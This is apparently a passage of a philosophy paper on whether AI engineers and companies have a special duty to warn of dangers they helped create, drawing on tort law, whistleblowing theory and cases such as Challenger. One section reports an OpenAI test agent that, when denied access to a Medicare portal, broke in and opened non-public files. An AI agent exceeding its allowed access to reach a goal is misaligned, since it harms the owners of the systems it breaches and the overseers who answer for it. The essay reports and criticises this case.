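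Jubb thinks contributors should pay in proportion to what they contributed, so a factory responsible for 20% of the waste pays 20% of the bill. His other doubt, which affects builders more directly, is about applying this rule within a complex organisation. It may be impossible to separate one person's contribution from everyone else's, and he doubts that contribution is even the right measure there. An incompetent concentration camp guard may have made the camp work less well, but he is still responsible. Jubb thinks this is because the guard willingly played his role and so shared the camp's aims.

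AI engineers work in complex organisations, so on Jubb's view contribution is a poor basis for holding them responsible. The explanation that fits the guard does not fit them either, because they do not aim at a catastrophe. Rival AI companies, which act separately, look more like the factories on the river. Jubb's account may therefore support a duty for companies more clearly than for their staff.

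His doubt is more serious for bills than for warnings, however, because only a bill has to be divided among contributors. We can't divide it without knowing whether an engineer contributed 2% or 12%, but we can decide whether she should contact a regulator if we know roughly whether her part was large or small.

### When almost everyone contributes

Blomfield argues that the usual focus on polluters leaves out others who contribute to climate harm. A flood harms a community only if the community is in its path and lacks the means to cope, so a corrupt government that neglected the flood defences also contributed. In one of her examples, a flood causes a loss of 60. The loss would have been 10 without climate change, and 20 without an earlier injustice that left the community vulnerable. Climate change therefore made a difference of 50 and the injustice a difference of 40. These add up to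 90, which is more than the whole loss, so no one can say what portion is due to emissions alone.

An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would have a similar structure. Maya's company built the model, investors funded it, chip makers supplied the processors, customers bought subscriptions, and regulators allowed the release. The electricity company may have relied on outdated software. If all of them contributed to the attack, a special duty to warn would apply to so many people that it would hardly differ from a duty everyone has.

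A defender of the principle might call the outdated software a background condition and the model the real cause. Blomfield rejects this kind of argument in the case of the poisoned water. If the residents live next to the companies because of racist zoning laws, the people behind those laws share responsibility, but the companies are still responsible too. Builders likewise cannot excuse themselves by blaming the electricity company.

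Because it is so hard to work out everyone's share, Blomfield suggests that it may be more practical to assign the costs of climate change by ability to pay. The equivalent for AI would be to assign the duty to warn by capacity, one of Miller's six factors, regardless of who had contributed.

Builders could instead be singled out by directness, control or knowledge of use. An engineer contributes more directly than an investor, since the engineer's code is part of the model and the investor only pays for it. But Barry holds that a country which sells arms to a dictator contributes to the terror he inflicts, and that knowingly providing the means of harm is a particularly bad way to contribute. An investor who knowingly funds a dangerous system could be in a similar position. Control is a better criterion, as Jubb's account suggests, because a customer who cancels a subscription changes almost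 nothing, while a senior researcher can influence what the company trains. Knowledge of use also distinguishes some builders from other contributors. A chip maker may know only that an AI company bought its processors, whereas an engineer may have seen the model break into a network. By the tests of control and knowledge, junior engineers who have little control and have seen no test results owe less than their colleagues, and an investor who sits on the board and reads the safety reports may owe as much as a senior researcher.

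But an outside expert who tests the model for a regulator may have plenty of control and knowledge without having contributed to building it. Barry argues that contribution still matters by comparing two cases at a swimming pool. In the first, a man carelessly knocks a woman in, and he must make very large sacrifices if that is the only way to save her. In the second, a man hears what sounds like someone struggling and carelessly fails to investigate or warn her. He does not seem to owe as much. Both men are careless, so the difference seems to come from who put her in danger. If the same holds for AI, Maya should be prepared to give up more than the outside expert to get a warning out, even if they know the same things.

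But in the pool case, one push endangers one person. Maya's contribution to an attack on the grid would also depend on hundreds of colleagues and on someone deciding to misuse the model. Barry's cases do not show how much of the extra duty remains when a contribution is that indirect.

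## Why someone who creates a danger must warn of it

The man at the pool has already put a woman in the water, but AI builders have not yet caused a catastrophe and may never cause one. It is therefore unclear what they have to put right. Some philosophers think that exposing people to a risk already harms or wrongs them, which would give builders something to make up for now. Another answer is that nothing needs repair yet, but whoever creates a danger must prevent the harm for the same reason they would have to repair it afterwards. A sceptic would reply that nobody has a duty to rectify anything until someone gets hurt.

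### Whether a risk is itself a harm

The hardest cases are pure risks, which never lead to an injury. According to Zhou's *Undesirably risky affairs*, the dominant view is that people exposed to such a risk suffer no harm. Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that they do, but adds that this does not settle whether anyone should be liable for it.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, bases a similar claim on autonomy. A person needs a range of options to run her own life, and a risk can remove some of them. Oberdiek compares a risk to a trap on a woodland path, which takes away the option of walking there safely even if nobody ever steps in it. He accepts that a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives in a city. An AI catastrophe might reach everyone, but it is hard to name an option that this risk has removed. People can still study,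 marry and save for retirement, though their plans are less secure.

A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, doubts that lost options are what makes a risk serious. Suppose you are sitting in a chair and plan to stay there. In one case, someone who intends to kill you is aiming a gun at you. In another, he has built a device that will kill you if you move. The device removes every option except sitting still, yet the gun seems worse because it will very probably kill you. Likewise, people worry about an AI catastrophe mainly because they might die in it.

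Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher who also criticised Honoré, thinks a risk cannot be a harm. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), he argues that someone suffers harm only if one of their interests becomes worse than it was. He discusses a careless taxi driver who breaks a passenger's leg, which makes the passenger miss a plane that crashes and kills everyone on board. Although the accident saved the passenger's life, the driver harmed the passenger by Perry's test, because the leg was sound before the accident. By the same test, a model that might help to cause a disaster has not yet harmed the people it would kill.

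*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe, 2022) reaches the same conclusion. If a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices, it is hard to say which of her interests the driver has interfered with. Rowe allows that the driver may still have wronged her.

A risk can also have harmful effects before anyone gets hurt. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes this claim from the claim that a risk is a harm in itself. Fear is an obvious example of these effects. But if builders harmed the public only by frightening people, a warning would make the harm worse, so fear is a poor basis for a duty to warn.

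In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) argues that imposing a risk on people can wrong and harm them by denying their moral status and so damaging their dignity. However, she considers only people who raise the chance of harm because they want the harm to happen. Her argument therefore covers a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, but not the engineers who trained the model.

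The argument for a duty to warn should therefore not depend on risk being a harm. Perry and Rowe both allow the weaker claim that imposing a risk can be a wrong, but a duty based on wrongdoing would leave out the blameless builders whom the argument is supposed to include. A builder who had a good justification, or no reason to suspect a risk, has probably wronged nobody.

### Preventing harm for the reason one would repair it

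In *The Priority of Respect over Repair*, Keating (2012) explains why people who wrongly harm others have to repair the damage. In his example, Arthur punches Jules in the nose. Arthur had a duty not to do this, and breaking it did not release him from it. Since he can no longer comply fully, the best he can do is repair the harm, which Keating calls "the next best way" of complying with the original duty. The legal philosopher John Gardner named this idea the continuity thesis.

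Keating writes about what people owe after they have done harm, but his reasoning also applies before the harm occurs. If Arthur has swung his fist and can still pull it back, he can comply with his duty in full, which is better than repairing the harm afterwards. A builder whose work might contribute to a catastrophe is in a similar position. As long as the catastrophe has not happened, she can still avoid harming anyone, and if she can't withdraw her work, warning people may be one of the few ways left to do so.

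This also explains why the duty falls on the person who created the danger. Both the builder and a bystander have a reason to speak, because a warning could save lives. The builder has a second reason: if she stays silent and people die, she will have helped to kill them.

Keating is writing about harm that people do *wrongly*, and a builder may have done nothing wrong when she did her work. But if, like the gardener who sees the shed smoking, she learns of the danger while she can still easily prevent the harm and does nothing, she can no longer call the result an innocent accident. A more serious limit is that the explanation applies only if the catastrophe would be partly her doing, and the extra reason to warn is very weak if her link to the catastrophe is very weak.

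The sceptic may be right that a builder has nothing to *rectify*, in the ordinary sense of the word, before a catastrophe, but that does not show that she has no special duty to prevent one. The law of negligence gives some support to the first point. Adar and Perry (2023; a different Perry) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that victims cannot claim for mere exposure to risk, even when the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable, a rule they want to change. But the rule concerns who can sue. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody owes the children no compensation, but he still should have slowed down.

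### How the law treats people who create dangers

Courts in England and the United States have long distinguished between creating a danger and failing to remove one. Abraham and Kendrick (2023) illustrate this with a road accident. A driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is liable, but a bystander who fails to rescue the pedestrian is not. A person who innocently creates a danger and then does nothing about it falls between the driver and the bystander.

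The best-known English case is *R v Miller*. In August 1980 James Miller, who was squatting in a house in Birmingham, fell asleep while smoking and accidentally set his mattress on fire. He woke, moved to another room and left the fire to spread, causing £800 of damage. His lawyers argued that he had no guilty state of mind when he started the fire and took no action afterwards. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument in 1982 and upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock saw no reason to excuse someone who fails to take measures within his power "to counteract a danger that one has oneself created".

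The squatter did not have to fight the fire himself. He could have called the fire brigade, which is a form of warning. If another squatter had seen the same smoke and gone back to bed, he would have known just as much. The only difference is that the second man would not have started the fire, and English criminal law imposes no general duty to deal with fires that other people start.

In a later case, a man did not warn a police officer who questioned him that he had a needle in his pocket. In 2003 the High Court held that his silence could be an assault because he had created the danger to her.

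In the United States, similar rules appear in the Restatements, summaries of the law which courts may choose to follow. They are written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 321 of the first Restatement of Torts (1934), someone who does something that seems safe, and later realises or should realise that it puts others at unreasonable risk, must take reasonable care to stop the risk from taking effect. The Second Restatement (1965) kept this rule. Section 39 of the Third combines it with a related one, so that a person whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must use reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if the conduct was lawful.

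In a review for Jotwell, Nora Freeman Engstrom gives several examples of people who learn that they have unknowingly put someone in danger. A doctor fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before anyone knew it was dangerous. Once he learns of the danger, he has to warn her. In another example, Mel lends his car to a neighbour, believing it works properly. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish, but Mel doesn't tell the neighbour, who is hurt the next day when the brakes fail. Mel was blameless when he lent the car, but he may be liable for failing to warn the neighbour.

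Section 39 limits the duty in two ways. First, the harm must be of a type characteristic of the conduct. If Bill takes a friend to a basketball game and the friend falls down the stairs, Bill has no duty under this section to help him, because falling is not a characteristic risk of taking someone to a game. Second, the duty requires only reasonable care, so a driver whose car has stalled may sometimes meet it by sitting still.

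Applied to AI, the first limit would distinguish a researcher who trained a model to find weaknesses in software from one who built a program for reading X-rays that somebody later adapted for an attack, because break-ins are a characteristic risk of the first researcher's work. Under the requirement of reasonable care, a builder would not have to give every possible warning, however useless or dangerous.

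Manufacturers have a similar duty when they discover a danger after selling a product. Under section 10 of the Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a seller must give a warning if a reasonable person in its position would do so. That is the case when four conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
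- The warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

An AI company could easily meet these conditions for its business customers, whose addresses it has. If it found that criminals could take over its customers' copies of a model, it could tell them to switch the model off. The general public is harder to warn, because the company cannot contact everyone and few people could do anything about the danger alone. The burden would also be different for an individual engineer, who might lose her job over a warning that would only embarrass the company.

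Critics complain that the Third Restatement goes too far in extending affirmative duties, which are duties to act to protect others. Schwartz and Appel (2011), in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*, warn that its chapter on these duties could greatly expand liability. But they mainly object to sections other than section 39, such as one that lets judges derive new duties from statutes. They call section 39 "familiar Restatement territory".

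The more direct criticism of section 39 is about how much it covers. Stapleton (2009) points out that the Restatement never defines what it means to create a risk. This gap is serious because, as Oberdiek (2017) observes in *Imposing Risk*, risk is everywhere in modern life, from cars to chemicals and building sites. Without a definition, section 39 could, like the contribution principle, give almost everyone a special duty.

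Many judges seem reluctant to apply the rule. Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025), in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, count 31 jurisdictions where at least one court has applied it and no court has rejected it. Yet they find that courts often don't even mention it in cases it fits, and they propose a further limit to make it more acceptable. Steenson (2023) notes that some states have rejected the Third Restatement's approach to duty altogether. The Supreme Court of Arizona did so in 2018, when it held that an employer had no duty to protect people outside the workplace from asbestos fibres that workers had carried home on their clothes, even though the fibres came from the employer's own materials.

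These cases show that courts can treat creating a danger, even innocently, as a reason to require someone to act. But the rules are only analogies, and they do not show that AI researchers have a legal duty to warn anyone. A court would first have to decide whether an employee who wrote part of a model had created the risk at all, and the squatter's case does not help with that because he started his fire alone. The rules also do not prove that bystanders have a weaker moral duty, since judges have practical reasons not to hold bystanders liable, such as the difficulty of choosing which of fifty onlookers to punish.

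### The Citicorp Center

The engineer William LeMessurier faced this situation in 1978. He had designed the structure of the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey Manhattan tower that opened in 1977 and stands on columns under the middle of each side instead of the corners. After learning that the contractors had bolted joints he expected them to weld, he checked how the tower would cope with diagonal winds. He calculated that if a power cut disabled the device that steadied the building, a storm strong enough to bring it down would hit New York about once every 16 years.

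LeMessurier expected lawsuits and perhaps the end of his career, but he told the bank that owned the tower. City officials also learned of the problem. Welders strengthened the joints at night, and officials prepared a plan to evacuate the neighbourhood. In its public statements, the bank gave no idea of the danger. The people who worked in the tower or lived near it found out only in 1995, when *The New Yorker* published the story.

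If LeMessurier's duty was to prevent a collapse, telling the people who could fix the building was probably enough. The bank had the money and authority to act, a collapse would have badly harmed it, and he could check the repairs himself. A public announcement might have caused panic without making the building any stronger. But the evacuation plan depended on forecasters seeing a storm in time, and on thousands of people who were unaware of the danger leaving quickly.

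The secrecy is harder to defend if people have a claim to know about serious risks that others impose on them, as Oberdiek's concern with autonomy suggests. An office worker who knew about the joints could have stayed at home on windy days. By not telling her, LeMessurier and the bank made that choice for her. The fear of panic cannot explain why they said nothing after the repairs, when other engineers could have learned from the mistake.

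A private warning is less likely to be enough for AI. Welders knew how to strengthen the tower, but nobody has a proven way to keep control of AI systems that are more intelligent than people. The bank had every reason to repair its own building, while an AI company may profit from releasing a model that its engineers consider dangerous, and other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. A rival company might also build the same model. If an engineer tells only her managers and they deal with the danger, she has done what LeMessurier did. If they ignore her, she has to consider who else could act.

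Unlike the office worker, people who learn about a dangerous AI model would also have to act mainly through their governments. That takes longer than avoiding a building on a windy day, so a warning about AI may have to come much earlier.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, by having it research public spending on medicine. When the agent was denied access to some information on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it broke in and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

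OpenAI was slow to tell anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents the government released in November. The agent broke into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Nobody at the agency that runs the portal noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

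In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, according to Kwon, OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". This seems right, because while OpenAI checked the facts, the portal remained open to anyone else who found the same weakness. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Even a late warning from an insider can therefore reveal a danger that outsiders might not have discovered on their own.

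The case helps to show how contributing to a danger adds to the duty to warn of it. Even an unconnected security expert who found the weakness in the government's software should have reported it. But only OpenAI had sent an agent through it, so the company also had to explain what the agent had done, help the agency check for damage and make sure somebody read its message. An outsider could more reasonably have sent an email and done nothing more.

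As in New York, telling officials did not mean telling the public. The agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree that it would publish nothing without mutual consent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach later that month. He complained that OpenAI had taken too long to inform the government, ITPro reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Keeping quiet for a few days while staff secured the portal is easier to justify than keeping quiet about a skyscraper for 17 years.

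Some of what OpenAI should have done also applies to a researcher who discovers that her work has created a danger. She does not need to understand everything before she speaks, as long as she says what she is unsure about. Sending a message to someone who will probably never read it is not enough.

But a researcher cannot simply take over her company's duty to warn. The company can investigate an incident, brief a government and speak in its own name. She may have seen only part of the evidence, and she may have promised to keep it confidential. She should normally begin by pressing the company to warn the public. Whether she may warn outsiders without its approval is a question for theories of whistleblowing.

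OpenAI also both created the danger and knew about it, but the employees who created it may not have been the ones who knew. An engineer might have trained the agent without hearing about the break-in, which a colleague with no part in the training might have found in the records. The colleague had to report the break-in because she knew about it and because reporting it was her job. The engineer had nothing to report in August, but once she heard, she had her own reason to make sure the Australians were told everything they needed, because she had trained the agent that broke in.

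## Taking part in wrongdoing as a reason to disclose it

If OpenAI had decided to tell the Australian government nothing, the engineer who trained the agent would have had to stay silent or become a whistleblower. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who tries to stop what she justifiably believes is serious wrongdoing there by reporting it to someone she is not authorised to contact. Some philosophers think she must do this when she can prevent harm, while others think she must because her silence would make her a party to the wrong.

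### The standard theory

The business ethicist Richard De George developed what philosophers now call the standard theory. It has five conditions, which TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has told her immediate superior about the threat and her objection to it, and has concluded that he will do nothing effective.
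3. She has tried the organisation's other internal procedures, or as many of them as the danger allows.
4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

De George holds that an employee may disclose if she meets the first three conditions and must disclose if she meets all five. (Some summaries, including Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle*, require all five for permission.) According to Ethics Sage, the theory rests on the principle that people must prevent serious harm to others if they can do so with little sacrifice.

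None of the five conditions concerns whether the person contributed to the wrongdoing. A caterer at an AI company who found a damning test report in a meeting room would have the same duty as the engineer who trained the model, provided her evidence and chances of success were as good. So although the theory applies only to members of an organisation, its reason for requiring them to speak would apply equally to a bystander.

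### The complicity theory

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory does not fit what we know about whistleblowers. He describes three paradoxes:

- The paradox of burden is that the theory relies on a duty to help when helping costs little, but whistleblowers often suffer badly. *Whistle-blowing and morality* cites Alford's observation that most whistleblowers who lose their jobs go on to lose their homes.
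- The paradox of missing harm is that some whistleblowers reveal a wrong, such as a false record, that is not about to injure anyone.
- The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they reveal. If they can seldom expect to, the theory seldom requires them to speak.

Davis's alternative is the complicity theory. It requires someone to reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of the public such as a regulator, when six conditions hold:

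1. What she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation.
2. She is a voluntary member of that organisation.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
4. She believes that her work will contribute more or less directly to the wrong if she does not reveal what she knows.
5. She is justified in holding both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

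The list does not require her to expect success, nor does it excuse her if she would suffer greatly for speaking. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, explains that on this view complicity is wrong whatever its consequences. This helps with the paradox of burden, because most people accept that we should give up more to avoid doing wrong than to help others. An engineer must refuse to sign a false safety certificate even if she would lose her job, but few would say that she must give up her job to help a stranger.

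The complicity theory is concerned with work that is still contributing to a wrong, whereas the gardener whose bonfire burned a shed owes something because of what he has already done. The Ford Pinto, a small car launched in 1971, shows how long work can keep contributing. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits* recounts that Ford's engineers found that a collision from behind could push the fuel tank onto bolts on the axle and start a fire. They told executives and proposed repairs costing at most about $10 a car, but Ford went ahead without the repairs. Someone leaked documents about the decision to the press in 1977. An engineer who had designed the tank years earlier was still contributing to the danger each time Ford sold a car.

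On the complicity theory, he should have disclosed the danger even if Ford would have carried on, because disclosing it would have ended his part in the wrong. But disclosure does not always have this effect. A getaway driver who tells a robber that theft is wrong and then drives him to the bank is still an accomplice. Similarly, a researcher who publicly condemns her company's latest model is still taking part if she goes back to training it. Disclosure alone ends a person's part only when the wrong depends on their silence, as a cover-up does, and in other cases they must also stop doing the work.

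### Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Davis tests his theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, a senior scientist at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. According to Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*, he began work in 1985 to improve the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. He had alerted managers to problems with the seals as early as January that year, but *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) reports that NASA launched several more shuttles without correcting them.

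On the evening of 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch the shuttle Challenger. The engineers were worried because cold makes the seals harder and less elastic. TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision* recounts that the company withdrew its advice after some discussion. Challenger exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board. Boisjoly's testimony to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, indicated that senior managers at NASA and Thiokol had known about the faulty seals and had gone ahead against the engineers' recommendation.

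Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013) treats Boisjoly's warnings before the Challenger launch as "tragically ineffective" whistleblowing. But he gave those warnings to his own managers and to NASA, and Davis's test concerns his later testimony to the commission. Even that testimony is an unusual example of whistleblowing, because the commission was an approved forum. *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says he stood out because his account differed from his managers'.

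The standard theory does not easily explain why Boisjoly had to testify as he did. The crew were already dead, and a misleading official record harms people only if "harm" means little more than "wrong". He also suffered for speaking, since Thiokol retaliated against him, according to *Whistleblowing*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The complicity theory explains his duty more simply. If Thiokol was misleading the commission about a decision in which Boisjoly had taken part, his silence would have helped it to do so.

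Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misunderstands it and misreads cases such as Challenger and the Pinto. They have a good answer to the paradox of burden, because De George asks only that the burden be reasonable, and a reasonable burden might be heavy when lives are at stake. They can answer the paradox of failure by saying that the whistleblower needed only good reason to expect success when she spoke. They can also say that there was still harm to prevent in Boisjoly's case, since NASA meant to fly the shuttle again and another crew might have died if nobody had understood the first accident.

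The theories would have different implications if NASA had already scrapped the shuttle and no other rocket used similar seals. Under the standard theory, Boisjoly would then have little reason to make such a sacrifice by testifying, but it still seems wrong for him to help his employer mislead the commission. This judgement supports Davis, though not conclusively, because an ordinary duty not to deceive an official inquiry would also explain it.

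The night before the Challenger launch is a harder case for Davis's complicity theory. Boisjoly could have telephoned a newspaper after the managers overruled him. He had little reason to think this would stop the launch, and people who had heard his evidence were unconvinced, so the standard theory probably did not require him to call. The complicity theory did require it if he justifiably and correctly believed that the launch was a serious moral wrong to which his work was contributing. Many people would find it harsh to say that he failed in his duty by not making a call that was unlikely to work. Davis could reply that the managers' decision was a terrible misjudgement but not a serious moral wrong. Many AI companies could then defend their own decisions in the same way.

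### Three AI employees

A hypothetical AI company openly says its models might one day cause a catastrophe. Nadia, a researcher there, thinks the company's work is reckless. Her colleague Tom thinks it is dangerous but justified, because other companies would do it worse. Ingrid agrees with Nadia but left the company two years ago. The table applies Davis's conditions to each.

| Condition | Nadia | Tom | Ingrid |
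|---|---|---|---|
| Information comes from her or his work | Met, if she knows something the public does not | Met, on the same terms | Met, but the information may be out of date |
| Voluntary member | Met | Met | Not met |
| Believes the company is doing serious wrong | Met | Not met | Met |
| Believes her or his work will contribute to that wrong | Met | Not met | Met only if she believes the company still uses her work |
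| Beliefs are justified | Disputed | Does not arise | Disputed |
| Beliefs are true | Disputed | Does not arise | Disputed |

Nadia would find it hard to show that her company is doing serious moral wrong. In the Challenger and Pinto cases, people inside the company knew about a defect that the public did not. Nadia's company admits the danger, and can add that the government allows its work and its customers want the products. She could answer that admitting a risk does not entitle anyone to impose it on the public. She may be right, but informed people disagree, so she cannot easily show that her belief is justified and true.

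The company's openness causes a second problem for her. If its wrong is building dangerous models, and everyone knows it builds them, she may have nothing to reveal. She would then have to resign to stop being complicit. The theory gives her a much clearer duty to speak about a narrower wrong that the company conceals. If it told a regulator that it had completed safety tests it had skipped, and her work was helping to bring the untested model to market, she could meet all six conditions without settling whether advanced AI should exist.

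Tom has no duty under the theory, because he does not believe that the company is doing wrong. This result is awkward because his salary gives him a motive to believe that the work is justified. Davis could change the condition to also cover people who *ought* to believe that their organisation is doing wrong. Tom's excuse would then depend on whether it matters that others would do worse. Even without this change, Tom might have a duty for another reason, since the theory gives only one set of conditions under which someone must disclose. He could also think the company's work justified overall and still recognise that lying to a regulator is wrong. He would then be in the same position as Nadia on the skipped tests.

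Ingrid has left the company, so the theory as Davis states it does not apply to her. That restriction seems too narrow, since a Ford engineer who resigned in 1972 would have left behind a fuel tank that Ford went on selling for years. The theory could easily be extended to people who were voluntary members when they did the work. But if the company has since replaced everything Ingrid built, her work no longer contributes anything and she has no complicity left to end, though she might still be outcome-responsible for the risk she took. A duty to warn for people who have left the field, such as Hinton, must therefore rest mainly on arguments about what they did in the past.

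The standard theory treats the three differently. Under this theory, it doesn't matter whether Tom thinks his company is doing wrong, but he would probably say that a disclosure that slowed his company down would help its worse rivals and so prevent no harm. Nadia needs evidence that the company *will* do serious harm, which is hard to get for a catastrophe that may never happen. Ingrid may have as much evidence as Nadia, but she can no longer use internal procedures, and her old colleagues can more easily dismiss what she knows as out of date.

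### Disclosure as part of the job

Both theories treat whistleblowing as something an individual does when her organisation has let her down. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) contrast this kind of view with one they have defended, on which whistleblowing is an ordinary duty of an organisation's members, who must answer to one another for how they do their jobs. Jing explains that, on this second view, people in an organisation depend on one another to perform their roles properly, so wrongdoing by one of them threatens the working of the whole. A colleague who reports it helps the organisation correct itself.

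If that is right, Davis gives too much weight to whether the whistleblower's own work contributed. The complicity theory might not cover the OpenAI employee who found the Medicare break-in if she had no part in training the agent, even though reporting it was her job. In NSPE's example of the DC-10 airliner, many people knew of a problem with the cargo door, but nobody blew the whistle. The problem was implicated in a 1974 crash near Paris that killed 346 people. A duty that covered only those whose work contributed to the danger would also have left out some of the people who knew.

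Jing objects that this approach relies on organisations already being transparent and willing to correct themselves. Secretive organisations, such as intelligence agencies, cannot be fully open about what they do, and an AI company that guards its methods from competitors may be similar. A duty to report wrongdoing internally also does not settle what an employee should do if the company ignores her report, which is when the public most needs her to speak.

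*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* makes two related criticisms of Ceva and Ferretti's account of corruption. The first is that disclosure should be a last resort rather than a routine practice. The second is that the account does not distinguish enough between degrees of involvement, even though people in a hierarchy differ in how much they can resist a wrong and how much they contribute to it. The second criticism supports a compromise in which everyone at a company has some duty to report wrongdoing, and those whose work sustains it have a stronger one.

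Minnesota State instead ties the duty to professional status. It holds that professionals have a duty to serve the public good, so those whose work contributes to harm must object internally and, if that fails, tell the public. It regards whistleblowing by anyone else as admirable but optional. AI researchers don't need a licence, so a duty that depended on belonging to a profession might not apply to many of them. Davis's account fits them better because it requires only voluntary membership of the organization.

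In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose rules under which an AI agent could report wrongdoing by the company that made it. The agent would normally report to the company's compliance staff, and could go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases. The complicity theory offers no reason to build such an agent, since software does not voluntarily belong to any organization. The engineers who build it do belong voluntarily to the company, and Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether the European Union's protections for whistleblowers would cover people who delegate their disclosures to a machine.

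## The view that knowledge, not contribution, creates the duty

On the knowledge view, anyone who knows of a grave danger and can warn people with only modest sacrifice must do so, and having helped to create the danger adds nothing to this duty. Suppose a caterer finds a test report in a meeting room showing that an AI model could kill people. She did nothing to build the model, but she should not ignore the report, because she knows about the danger and can warn somebody. On this view, an engineer who built the model must speak for the same reason alone.

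The view is attractive because warnings are meant to protect people, and they can do so whoever gives them. It also explains why builders, who usually know more than outsiders, *seem* to have a special duty. People who hold the view needn't work out whether a particular engineer's share of the work made any difference.

### The duty to aid

The knowledge view rests on the general duty to help people in serious need, which Singer applies to global poverty. In his example, a passer-by must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even though he will ruin his clothes and did not push the child in.

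It is harder to say how much the passer-by must give up. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry and Øverland (2011) examine three principles Singer has proposed. The most demanding requires us to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything "of comparable moral importance", which could mean giving up almost everything except our lives. Another excuses us only from "morally significant" sacrifices, a phrase Barry and Øverland find obscure. The most recent excuses us only from sacrifices nearly as important as what they would prevent.

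To apply this last principle, Barry and Øverland imagine a third person who can save either a stranger's life or several other people's hands. He should save the life, so a hand is not nearly as important as a life. Singer's principle would therefore require us to lose a hand to save a stranger. Barry and Øverland think this is too much to require, and argue that a bystander ordinarily has to make only a moderate sacrifice, even to save a child right in front of her.

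Writers on medical ethics often set the limit lower still, at a minimal sacrifice. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, doubt this. Many people think that a man should push his expensive sports car in front of a train if that is the only way to save a child on the track. Psychiatrists have a duty to warn people threatened by a dangerous patient, even though they did not make the patient dangerous. They have this duty though in the United States a doctor who breaches confidentiality may face civil or criminal liability. So the knowledge view may sometimes require warnings that involve a large sacrifice by the speaker.

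Rulli and Millum also worry that a duty to rescue has no clear boundary, because we could easily help so many people. This is less of a problem for warnings. A warning is useful only if people learn something new from it or start paying attention because of it, and someone who has merely read about AI in the newspaper can seldom achieve either. The duty therefore falls mainly on people with inside information or a large audience.

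### Five ways to share responsibility

Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, ask who should help guide AI in a good direction. They borrow five principles from the debate about who should deal with climate change. The table shows who should help under each principle.

| Principle | Who should do most |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whoever can achieve most, usually governments and large companies |
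| Equality | Everyone as equally as possible, or whoever can make AI's risks and benefits more equal |
| Desert | Those whose work creates AI's risks or possible benefits |
| Need | Those most vulnerable to AI, or whoever can best protect them |
| Ability | Those with relevant knowledge, money, control or influence |

Desert is the only principle that makes contribution a reason in itself. It usually applies to what people have already done, such as making a mess, so Persson and Hedlund extend it to creating a risk. They conclude that people who work with AI have a greater responsibility for the direction its development takes. But they leave open whether this covers what those people do as consumers and citizens as well as at work. A researcher who warns the public against her employer's wishes is acting as a citizen, so this is the most important question for her.

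Basing duties on ability is closer to the knowledge view. Persson and Hedlund argue that ability matters whichever principle we prefer, because nobody can have a duty to do what she is unable to do. They add that when we agree something needs doing, being able to help is itself some reason to help. They also note that people can become more able. If the public should have a say in how AI develops, those who know more should help it understand the choices. Someone with unpublished test results can do this for many people at once, whether she built the model or found the results by chance.

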